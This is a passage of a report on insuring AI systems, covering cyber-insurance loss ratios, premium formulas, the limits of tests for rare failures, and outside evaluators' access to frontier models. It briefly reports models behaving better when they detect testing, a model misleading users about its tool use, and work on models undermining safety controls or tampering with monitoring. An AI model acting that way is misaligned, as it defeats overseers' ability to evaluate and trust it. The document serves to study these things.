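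Trout concedes that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers charge each customer the right price, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt. If an insurer charges a careful and a careless company $50,000 each, and their expected claims are $20,000 and $40,000 respectively, its overall loss ratio is a healthy 60% even though the careful company is overpaying.

### Skill, customers or luck

Trout and colleagues look for skill by comparing insurers. They divide the 20 largest US cyber insurers into quartiles by loss ratio. From 2018 to 2024, the best quartile's loss ratio averaged 29%. The gap between the best and worst quartiles was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. They take this as a sign that disciplined underwriters suffered fewer and smaller claims.

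The wider gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the overall loss ratio also rose that year, from 44.8% to 67.8%, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021). If every insurer's ratio had risen in the same proportion, the gap would have grown to about 80 points without any insurer improving relative to the others. The best quarter of any group will beat the average in any given year, even if the results are random, so the test is whether the same insurers keep doing well.

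Woods and Wolff list results for individual insurers, which make it possible to check. These are five of them, with loss ratios rounded to the nearest percentage point:

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford (not the boiler insurer) | 16 | 32 | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Beazley | 8 | 22 | 48 | 39 | 20 |
| Axis | 7 | 19 | 46 | 105 | 86 |
| Liberty Mutual | 63 | 39 | 23 | 30 | 95 |
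| AIG | 36 | 55 | 101 | 131 | 48 |

Luck clearly affects these results. Liberty Mutual had the highest ratio on the full list in 2018, the lowest in 2020 and the highest again in 2022. Axis looked like one of the best underwriters in the market for three years, then paid out more than it earned in premiums in 2021.

But luck probably doesn't explain Hartford and Beazley. Twelve insurers on the list have figures for all five years, and these two each ranked among the best three in four of those years. If the rankings were random, a given insurer would have about a 1.6% chance of doing that, so it would be surprising if two of the twelve did. This calculation overstates the evidence against luck, because it treats the years as independent when insurers keep many of the same customers from one year to the next.

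The customers remain a possible explanation. An insurer that mainly covers small firms with little worth stealing may do well for years without knowing much about security. A low loss ratio can also result from high prices. An insurer with $1 million of claims has a ratio of 50% if it collected $2 million in premiums and 20% if it collected $5 million, though its customers are no safer in the second case. Trout treats ratios below 40% as a possible sign of overcharging, and the best quarter's average of 29% is below that threshold.

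Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurers may have made those companies safer, or safer companies may have been more likely to buy insurance. To separate skill from the other explanations, an insurer would have to show that its assessments predicted claims among customers of similar size in the same industry. A few cyber insurers probably do have some skill, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much of their success it explains.

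### How AI differs

A boiler inspector could often see corrosion, fractured plates and faulty safety valves. An AI agent's weaknesses may show up only when someone gives it a particular instruction, so looking at the system isn't enough. But a tester can run an agent through thousands of cases in a day and use it again afterwards, whereas Merrill's laboratory had to burn or smash many of the products it tested.

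Boilers and electrical goods were also fairly uniform. In 1916 American boilers came in two main types, and a factory inspector could check that lamps coming off the line matched the one in the laboratory. By contrast, a company can change its AI agent's instructions, tools or underlying model in an afternoon. Woods and Wolff explain that in cyber insurance, small firms are easier to model than large ones because there are many of them and they tend to use standard software. For the same reason, simple agents with standard settings should be easier to insure, and insurers may learn about them fastest. However, one flaw could affect all of these agents.

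In each earlier case, insurers could also find experts who didn't work for the company being assessed. Merrill learned electrical engineering at a university. Cyber insurers could turn to an established security industry. Insurers of ordinary AI products can also find outside experts, but insurers of frontier developers have far fewer to choose from.

The fast pace of AI development could help or hurt insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an AI agent, deploy it and learn from its use, compared with about 10 years for a car and 50 for a nuclear plant. They think insurers might therefore learn much faster than they did in the past. But insurers will also have less time to use each lesson before the technology changes. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories began investigating a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs. It published a standard for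 the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999, four years after the investigation began. If the length of task an AI agent can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double twelve times in a period that long.

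## Whether test results can predict losses

Tests of an AI agent can measure failures that happen often, and may support a reasonable price for insuring against them. They are much less informative about rare, expensive failures, where even an excellent result is consistent with a huge range of prices. No one seems to have published a comparison of AI test scores with later insurance claims.

### What the tests measure

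Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but an underwriter pricing a policy needs performance evaluations of the customer's own system. Trout and colleagues' examples measure how often an agent invents facts on typical tasks, how reliably it uses its tools, and whether it gets worse in long conversations. These evaluations produce a failure rate, which an insurer can use to set a price.

Suppose a red team gets an agent to send out customer records in 3 of 200 attempts. The insurer knows that a leak is possible and can estimate its cost. But 3 in 200 isn't the probability of a claim, because that rate depends on the red team's skill, and nobody knows how many real attackers will try. This matters most for frontier models. A tester can find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but not how many people will ask it for that help.

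In fault injection, or chaos testing, a tester deliberately corrupts one part of a system. The method comes from software engineering at companies such as Netflix and Amazon. It shows how far a failure can spread within one customer's system, but not whether a hundred customers' systems would fail on the same day.

### Turning test results into a premium

Trout and colleagues write their pricing method as a schematic formula:

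premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | Meaning | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of one failure | Similar losses without AI; red teaming for the worst case |
| Probability | Chance of a failure each time someone uses the system | Performance evaluations |
| Exposure | Number of uses during the policy | Usage records, or revenue as a rough substitute |
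| System specification | Adjustment for design and safeguards | Audits, red teaming, fault injection |
| Sector | Adjustment for the customer's industry | Judgement, until there are claims |
| Accumulation loading | Charge for losses that strike many customers together | Mostly judgement |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium the insurer wants to keep | The insurer's choice |

The earlier retailer, whose customer-service agent makes costly promises, has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. An insurer might take off 10% for good safeguards, then add 20% for the sector and 25% for accumulation, which gives $16,200. To keep 10% of the premium as profit, the insurer divides by 0.9 and charges $18,000. The tests helped to produce the $12,000 estimate, but the adjustments are largely judgement. Trout and colleagues think the accumulation loading is the least certain. They consider accumulation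 risk low or manageable for now, but expect that to change quickly.

The formula leaves out expenses, such as payments to brokers, claims staff and testers. If these expenses take 30% of the premium, the retailer's price rises from $18,000 to $27,000. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies adopting and insuring AI, builds its premium from separate charges for expected losses, losses under stress and expenses.

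The formula also lacks a separate charge for how much losses vary. Suppose one customer loses $10,000 every year, while another has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Both have an expected loss of $10,000, but the insurer needs much more capital to cover the second. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a premium that allows for this:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

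Here θ is an ordinary margin, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for that average loss. CVaR₉₅ is $10,000 for the steady customer and $200,000 for the risky one, so with θ at zero and λ at 0.1, they pay $11,000 and $30,000. In the paper's simulated market, a large charge for CVaR₉₅ (λ = 1) raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, though fewer customers bought cover.

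Multiplying the terms assumes that they don't affect each other, but they often will. Suppose 90% of an agent's orders are worth $100 and it gets 0.1% of them wrong, while 10% are worth $10,000 and it gets 1% wrong. If a wrong order loses its full value, the expected loss is about $10 per order. An underwriter who multiplies the average order value by the average failure rate gets about $2. Using the average loss per failed order instead of the average order value would fix this, but early on there may be too few failures to estimate that average.

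The insurer could also count the agent's filters twice. If the tester ran the agent with its filters on, the failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount for having filters would make the premium too low. Trout and colleagues present the formula as a sketch, so anyone turning it into a real rate would have to solve these problems.

### Gallagher Re's five criticisms of benchmarks

Benchmarks supply none of the terms in the formula. But developers publish benchmark scores for almost every new model, so an underwriter can find them far more easily than a test of the customer's own system. The Gallagher Re report by Pocock warns against relying on them. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists its five criticisms:

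- Benchmarks measure performance instead of behaviour, so a model with a high score can still hallucinate or misread instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this. It describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Keeping the questions private makes this harder.
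- Narrow tests encourage developers to build similar models, which may then fail in similar ways. This is plausible, but the dominance of three providers probably matters more.
- Current methods don't measure whether several insured companies' systems would fail together. A tester could start to find out by giving the same inputs to several products and counting how often they fail on the same ones.
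- The range of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and fixed safeguards can't cover it. This is true, but an insurer doesn't need to test every input. A random sample of real use can give a good estimate of common failures.

Gallagher Re also objects that several benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. It cites Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of about 95% on the science test GPQA Diamond and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score of about 98% on the programming test HumanEval.

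Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a limited number of questions. If those models score 95% and 93% on a 200-question test, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. They found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and more often in older ones. The exact count deserves some caution because, when they changed how they adjusted for test size, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking of benchmarks remained similar.

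Both of Gallagher Re's example models now have successors, and testers have started to replace the old tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model scores because the test was saturated. It added office tasks with private questions and a test of reasoning over 4,592 PDF pages. Private questions may not keep a test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that they had little effect on saturation, though this is weak evidence because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks studied were private.

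Insurers probably have less reason to worry about saturation than Gallagher Re suggests. They couldn't have used GPQA Diamond to identify careful customers even when most models failed it, and a harder science test won't help them do so either. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, by members of the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, also argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems.

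Scores can also depend heavily on how the tester treats refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when the testing company Vals AI had an older model answer the questions Fable 5 refused, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. An insurer would have to decide which score matters for its customer. A tutoring company might lose a subscriber because of a refusal, while a chemical supplier might avoid a lawsuit.

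Safety benchmarks are closer to what insurers need, but they have similar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% used single exchanges instead of conversations, 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. An agent that is rude to a customer and one that deletes the customer's records might therefore get the same score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that scores depended on how the tester ran them. The benchmarks measured concrete kinds of harm reasonably well, but not those that depend on values or context.

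### A thousand clean tests

A good evaluation of the customer's own agent avoids many of these problems, but it still can't show much about rare failures. The figures in this example are illustrative.

If an agent makes no serious mistakes on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from its real work, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. The chance of a clean run at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives roughly the same limit. But at a rate of 0.3%, a customer who runs a million tasks a year would see 3,000 serious mistakes.

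Suppose each mistake costs $2,000. The table shows the worst case that is still compatible with a clean result:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million tasks | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $600,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | $60,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $2,000 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the expected loss might be $6 million a year, or only $2,000 if the true failure rate is one in a million. The cost of each mistake is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from $500 to $20,000, the worst-case annual loss ranges from $1.5 million to $60 million.

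The insurer doesn't have to charge for the worst case, but its best estimate will depend heavily on what it assumed before the test. Two standard ways of estimating a failure rate from a test with no failures give about 1,000 and 500 failures a year, or expected losses of $2 million and $1 million. An insurer that has tested hundreds of similar agents can start from a better assumption, which may be the main benefit of the experience that specialists such as Armilla are gaining.

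Common failures are far easier to price. In the retailer's test, the agent made 12 bad promises in 10,000 conversations. The 95% range for the true rate is about 6 to 21 in 10,000, so the highest plausible price is about three and a half times the lowest, a spread an insurer can tolerate. Tests are therefore most useful for frequent, small losses, the kind Munich Re already covers.

Running three million tests is possible for a simple chatbot, but someone has to check the results. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people will have to look through them for real failures. The grader may also miss some failures, so the chatbot could have failed some tests even if no answers were flagged.

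*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends estimating a model's failure probability from repeated answers, then multiplying it by the expected number of queries to predict the number of failures. It finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast risk across a much larger set of questions. For each question in the test, the researchers estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it didn't give one this time. They then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities. The highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the researchers can fit a line and extend it to the larger set. When they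 used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten.

This improves on a test that finds no failures. But a factor of ten is the difference between a premium of $60,000 and one of $600,000. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones real users will ask.

### Why the range is wider in practice

The calculation for 1,000 clean tests assumed that every task was an independent draw from the agent's real work. Suppose instead that the tester wrote 50 tasks and made 20 small variations of each. If the agent handles all the variations of a task the same way, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then nearly 6%, or almost 60,000 mistakes a year.

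Defects that customers share widen the range further. In a simple model by Xu and colleagues, customers' losses are independent in most years, but with probability *q* a shared defect affects everyone. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average loss in a bad year − average loss in a normal year)²

Suppose *q*, the chance of a bad year, is 1%, and the average loss per customer is $10,000 in a normal year and $1 million in a bad one. The expected loss is about $20,000 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss stays near $98,500 however many customers the insurer signs up. To price this risk, the insurer needs to know how likely a bad year is and how much it would cost. Testing one customer's agent reveals neither, and it can't detect a defect introduced by a later model update.

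Unrepresentative tests can mislead insurers about which failures matter. Yu and colleagues give figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. It refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was also over 100 times more common. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic is gives about one bad answer in 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, but it doesn't match the paper's own inputs.)

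WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. A bank's customers would ask different questions, so an insurer would need the bank's own records to do this calculation properly. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better when they do.

### How well tests have predicted real use

The best evidence that tests can predict real failure rates comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had a new model write the next reply and used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After releasing the new model, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real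 conversations. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only some of the categories. In those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better than chance. These results strongly support testing systems on realistic work instead of only on difficult cases.

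In one forecast, Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If this behaviour had caused insured losses in proportion to its frequency, an insurer relying on the forecast would have collected about a twentieth of the premium it needed. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

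For GPT-5.4, the method also did only about as well on average as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, though the method did better where rates changed substantially. For insurers, a customer's recent failure rate may therefore be a good guide to next year's, as long as the customer's system doesn't change much.

Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. With public WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's own, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Williams and colleagues write that only AI developers have the best data, which is true of ChatGPT, but a retailer has records of its own agent's conversations. An insurer could ask the retailer to replay those conversations through a new model before switching to it, without needing OpenAI's records.

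Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because the tester can't let a new model delete real files or send real payments. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its staff's coding work. When the simulating model had access to the original code and past responses, a third model classified the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic simulation should give better forecasts, but this experiment mainly tested realism.

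Even a perfect version of the method would miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### From failures to claims

OpenAI's study predicts how often a model misbehaves, but an insurer also needs to know how often misbehavior leads to a claim and what the claim costs. Yu and colleagues use four more estimates to turn a test result into an expected loss. They start with a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of attempts to trick it. They assume that 1% of queries are such attempts, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average $31,591. Multiplying these together gives expected damages of about $14,000 a year.

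Only the 0.6% comes from testing the model. The 1% covers all attempts to trick a chatbot, and most of those presumably have nothing to do with copyright, so it is probably too high. Yu and colleagues describe the result as an order-of-magnitude illustration. With severe damages of $2.9 million per case, the same calculation gives about $1.25 million instead, and better testing of the model would not narrow that gap.

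Xu and colleagues try to price insurance for AI agents from traces, which are logs of every action an agent takes. They combine each trace with the value of what the agent could damage, because the same mistaken command is harmless in a test environment and very costly in a bank. In their simulated portfolio, charging every user of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and their method reduced it to $569. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated the simulated losses, and their pricing method uses the same kind of information as those rules. The result therefore shows that flat prices are unfair if those rules are right, but it can't show whether the rules are right.

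Xu and colleagues also tested their risk score on 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest signal concerns failed coding tasks rather than insured losses. They acknowledge that there are no records of settled claims for AI agents yet, and designed their method so that insurers can later replace its assumed costs with real ones.

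To link test results to losses, insurers would need a record for each policy, including those with no claims, of the test results when the policy began, the exact version and settings of the system, how much the customer used it, and every later incident and claim. CSIS wants the US government to set up an incident database at NIST, modelled on the one for aviation, and says this would supply the missing data on how often losses happen and how much they cost. The database would help, but it couldn't show whether high-scoring systems fail less often unless it also included test scores and usage. Trout and colleagues add that public incident databases rarely give the cost in dollars.

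Insurers would also need many policies to tell whether test scores predict claims. Suppose customers with good scores have a 1% chance of a claim each year and those with poor scores have a 2% chance. With 500 customers in each group, the insurer should expect 5 claims from the first and 10 from the second, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the insurer would need about 2,300 customers in each group for a year. Few specialist AI insurers are likely to have that many, so insurers would probably have to pool their records.

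Insurers could get an earlier answer from data on near misses. If staff catch 50 of an agent's mistakes for every one that leads to a claim, an insurer could learn within months whether test scores predict those mistakes. It would still have to wait for claims to find out which mistakes cost money.

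## How much developers let outsiders see

A retailer can let its insurer test the retailer's AI agent, but only the developer can let the insurer examine the underlying model. An insurer that wants to cover the developer, or to know whether one flaw could affect hundreds of policyholders, depends on what the developer shows outsiders.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author works at the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and its other authors include staff of the model evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Many of them would therefore gain from more auditing.

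### What each level of access can reveal

An assessor with public access can only send questions to the model and study the answers. That is enough to measure how often the model invents facts, and the retailer's insurer may need nothing more. But the public product has filters that block dangerous requests, so the assessor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the filters are hiding it. This matters to the developer's insurer because, if only the filters stop the model from helping with a cyberattack, a user who gets around them could cause a very large loss.

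Developers can offer much more than this:

- With "black-box" access, the assessor still sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. But the developer can provide unreleased versions, switch off the filters and show the reasoning the model writes before it answers.
- With "gray-box" access, the assessor also sees some of the model's internals and samples of the training and testing records.
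- With "white-box" access, the assessor can examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts to produce the model) and the activity inside the model as it works.

Some of an insurer's questions are about the company, such as who can approve a release after a failed test and how well the company guards the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. An assessor has to read internal records and interview staff to answer such questions.

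Brundage and colleagues combine both kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates:

| Level | What the assessor gets | Cost | What the assessor can find | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of black-box access and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
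| AAL-2 | Months of gray-box access, internal records and interviews | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the assessor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
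| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by one or more teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

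An insurer can probably manage with less assurance than a government checking an arms-control treaty. The two highest levels mainly add protection against a developer that lies, and insurers already have some because they can often cancel a policy or refuse a claim if the customer misrepresented the risk. AAL-2 would catch much of the carelessness an honest developer might overlook. But if an insurer refused a $2 billion claim after a catastrophe, the victims would go unpaid, so a government that requires insurance for their sake might want more than AAL-2.

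### The Mythos case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help, according to Trout and colleagues. Anthropic released it only to a vetted group of partners. Pocock, the Gallagher Re analyst, called this a fourth category of frontier model, after open-source, open-weight and proprietary models. Insurers could test a proprietary model that was on sale to the public, but they could test Mythos only if they were among the partners.

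Pocock feared that developers would keep their most capable models from the evaluators insurers rely on. But Pocock's article cites an evaluation of Mythos's cyber abilities that the UK's AI Security Institute published on April 13, so at least one independent body had tested the model before Gallagher Re's report came out in June. Restricted access was a bigger problem for insurers and any private testers they might hire.

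Outsiders have also tested later Mythos models. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks ready.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Ordinary underwriting is similar in that the applicant supplies most of the evidence.

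Independent evaluation of these models is therefore possible, but it doesn't yet give insurers what Pocock wants. METR was assessing how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and an insurer can't learn much from that about how often a company that uses the model will make a claim.

### Assessors move into the offices

Testing a model just before release can also come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally. It cites the recent incident at the AI company Hugging Face, which it says arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch. Apollo Research, an evaluation firm, wants to do this embedded work, so it has an interest in the argument. But the point matters for insurance because a developer could harm other companies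 with a model it has never sold.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

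METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

These terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but an insurer can trust a favourable review more if the developer could not have suppressed an unfavourable one.

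OpenAI had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

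Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can see the models' raw reasoning, records of past tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

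Transluce says the access in OpenAI's pilot isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

On the AVERI scale, Transluce's pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It includes access to internal documents, but it lasts only six weeks and covers one part of OpenAI's safety work. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 and may go beyond it in access to staff. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important difference for an insurer. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, Transluce's public report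 will have to leave out evidence about the models where those risks are greatest.

### What METR found in the private report

A disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report shows that access to a private version can reveal uncertainty behind a public claim. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

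METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public wording, that the acceleration was below two, was consistent with that figure but also with 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

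METR needed technical knowledge to calculate the 1.97 figure, but a generalist underwriter could have read both versions and noticed that the private one was much less certain. In this case, lack of access was a bigger obstacle than lack of expertise. METR didn't need to use the unreleased models. Between August 12 and October 29, it worked from test scores, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers.

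Non-public material had affected outsiders' conclusions before. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how quickly the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

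That assessment began before the October announcement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The narrower categories may allow METR to publish more in future. But one of them covers model architecture, so readers may still not see some of the technical evidence.

### Whether any of this reaches insurers

Insurers can read METR's published reports for free. Brundage and colleagues think audits could give insurers data for insuring developers and show them the risks in the models that their other customers build on. An insurer could then offer better terms to a business that chose an audited model.

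The cost of an audit needn't be a problem. In the earlier example, 2,000 companies used agents built on one model, and each paid a premium of about $50,000 before expenses. A $1 million AAL-2 audit spread across those policies would cost $500 per policy, or about 1% of the premium.

The findings would be harder to use. METR can tell an insurer that the risk of a catastrophe is low, but the insurer needs to know how low. On a policy with a $2 billion limit, a one-in-1,000 chance of a full loss each year means an expected annual loss of $2 million, while a one-in-100,000 chance means $20,000. An evaluator might reasonably call both risks low. An underwriter could do more with even a rough range of probabilities than with the word "low", though METR might not have enough evidence to defend the range.

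It also seems that insurers won't get the full reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An insurer could ask to see the full report as a condition of cover, or ask the assessor to answer a few questions in confidence.

*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Gallagher Re believes reinsurers can influence how openly developers have their models evaluated. This is plausible for smaller AI companies that need insurance to win customers. Insurers have less influence over a frontier developer, which already can't buy nearly as much cover as it might need and can pay some very large losses itself. An insurer offering $100 million of cover may be unable to demand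 documents that the developer considers worth far more.

### Why a developer might refuse

Developers worry about losing trade secrets. An assessor who works for several of them could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive material, such as information about computing power and training. Privacy law and export controls may also limit who can see certain data.

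Sharing information can also make a developer less secure, since a report describing how a filter fails would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Insurance increases the risk because many people handle an application. A broker may show it to several underwriters, who may then share it with reinsurers, and few of these firms are likely to protect documents as carefully as a frontier developer protects its weights.

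A developer may also fear that a claimant's lawyers will get hold of the report. Suppose an assessor writes that a filter misses one malicious request in 50. The developer then releases the model, and a victim of a cyberattack later sues. The report would help the victim show that the developer knew about the weakness. Lawyers already keep some findings about cyber incidents out of the record for this reason. If the developer shares a legally privileged report with an insurer, it may also lose the right to keep the report out of court.

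Brundage and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an audit can help a developer show it took reasonable care. This is true if the audit is favourable, or if the developer fixes the problems before release. But the developer has to agree to the audit before it knows the result, so a cautious lawyer might advise against putting the findings in writing, even if the engineers would welcome them.

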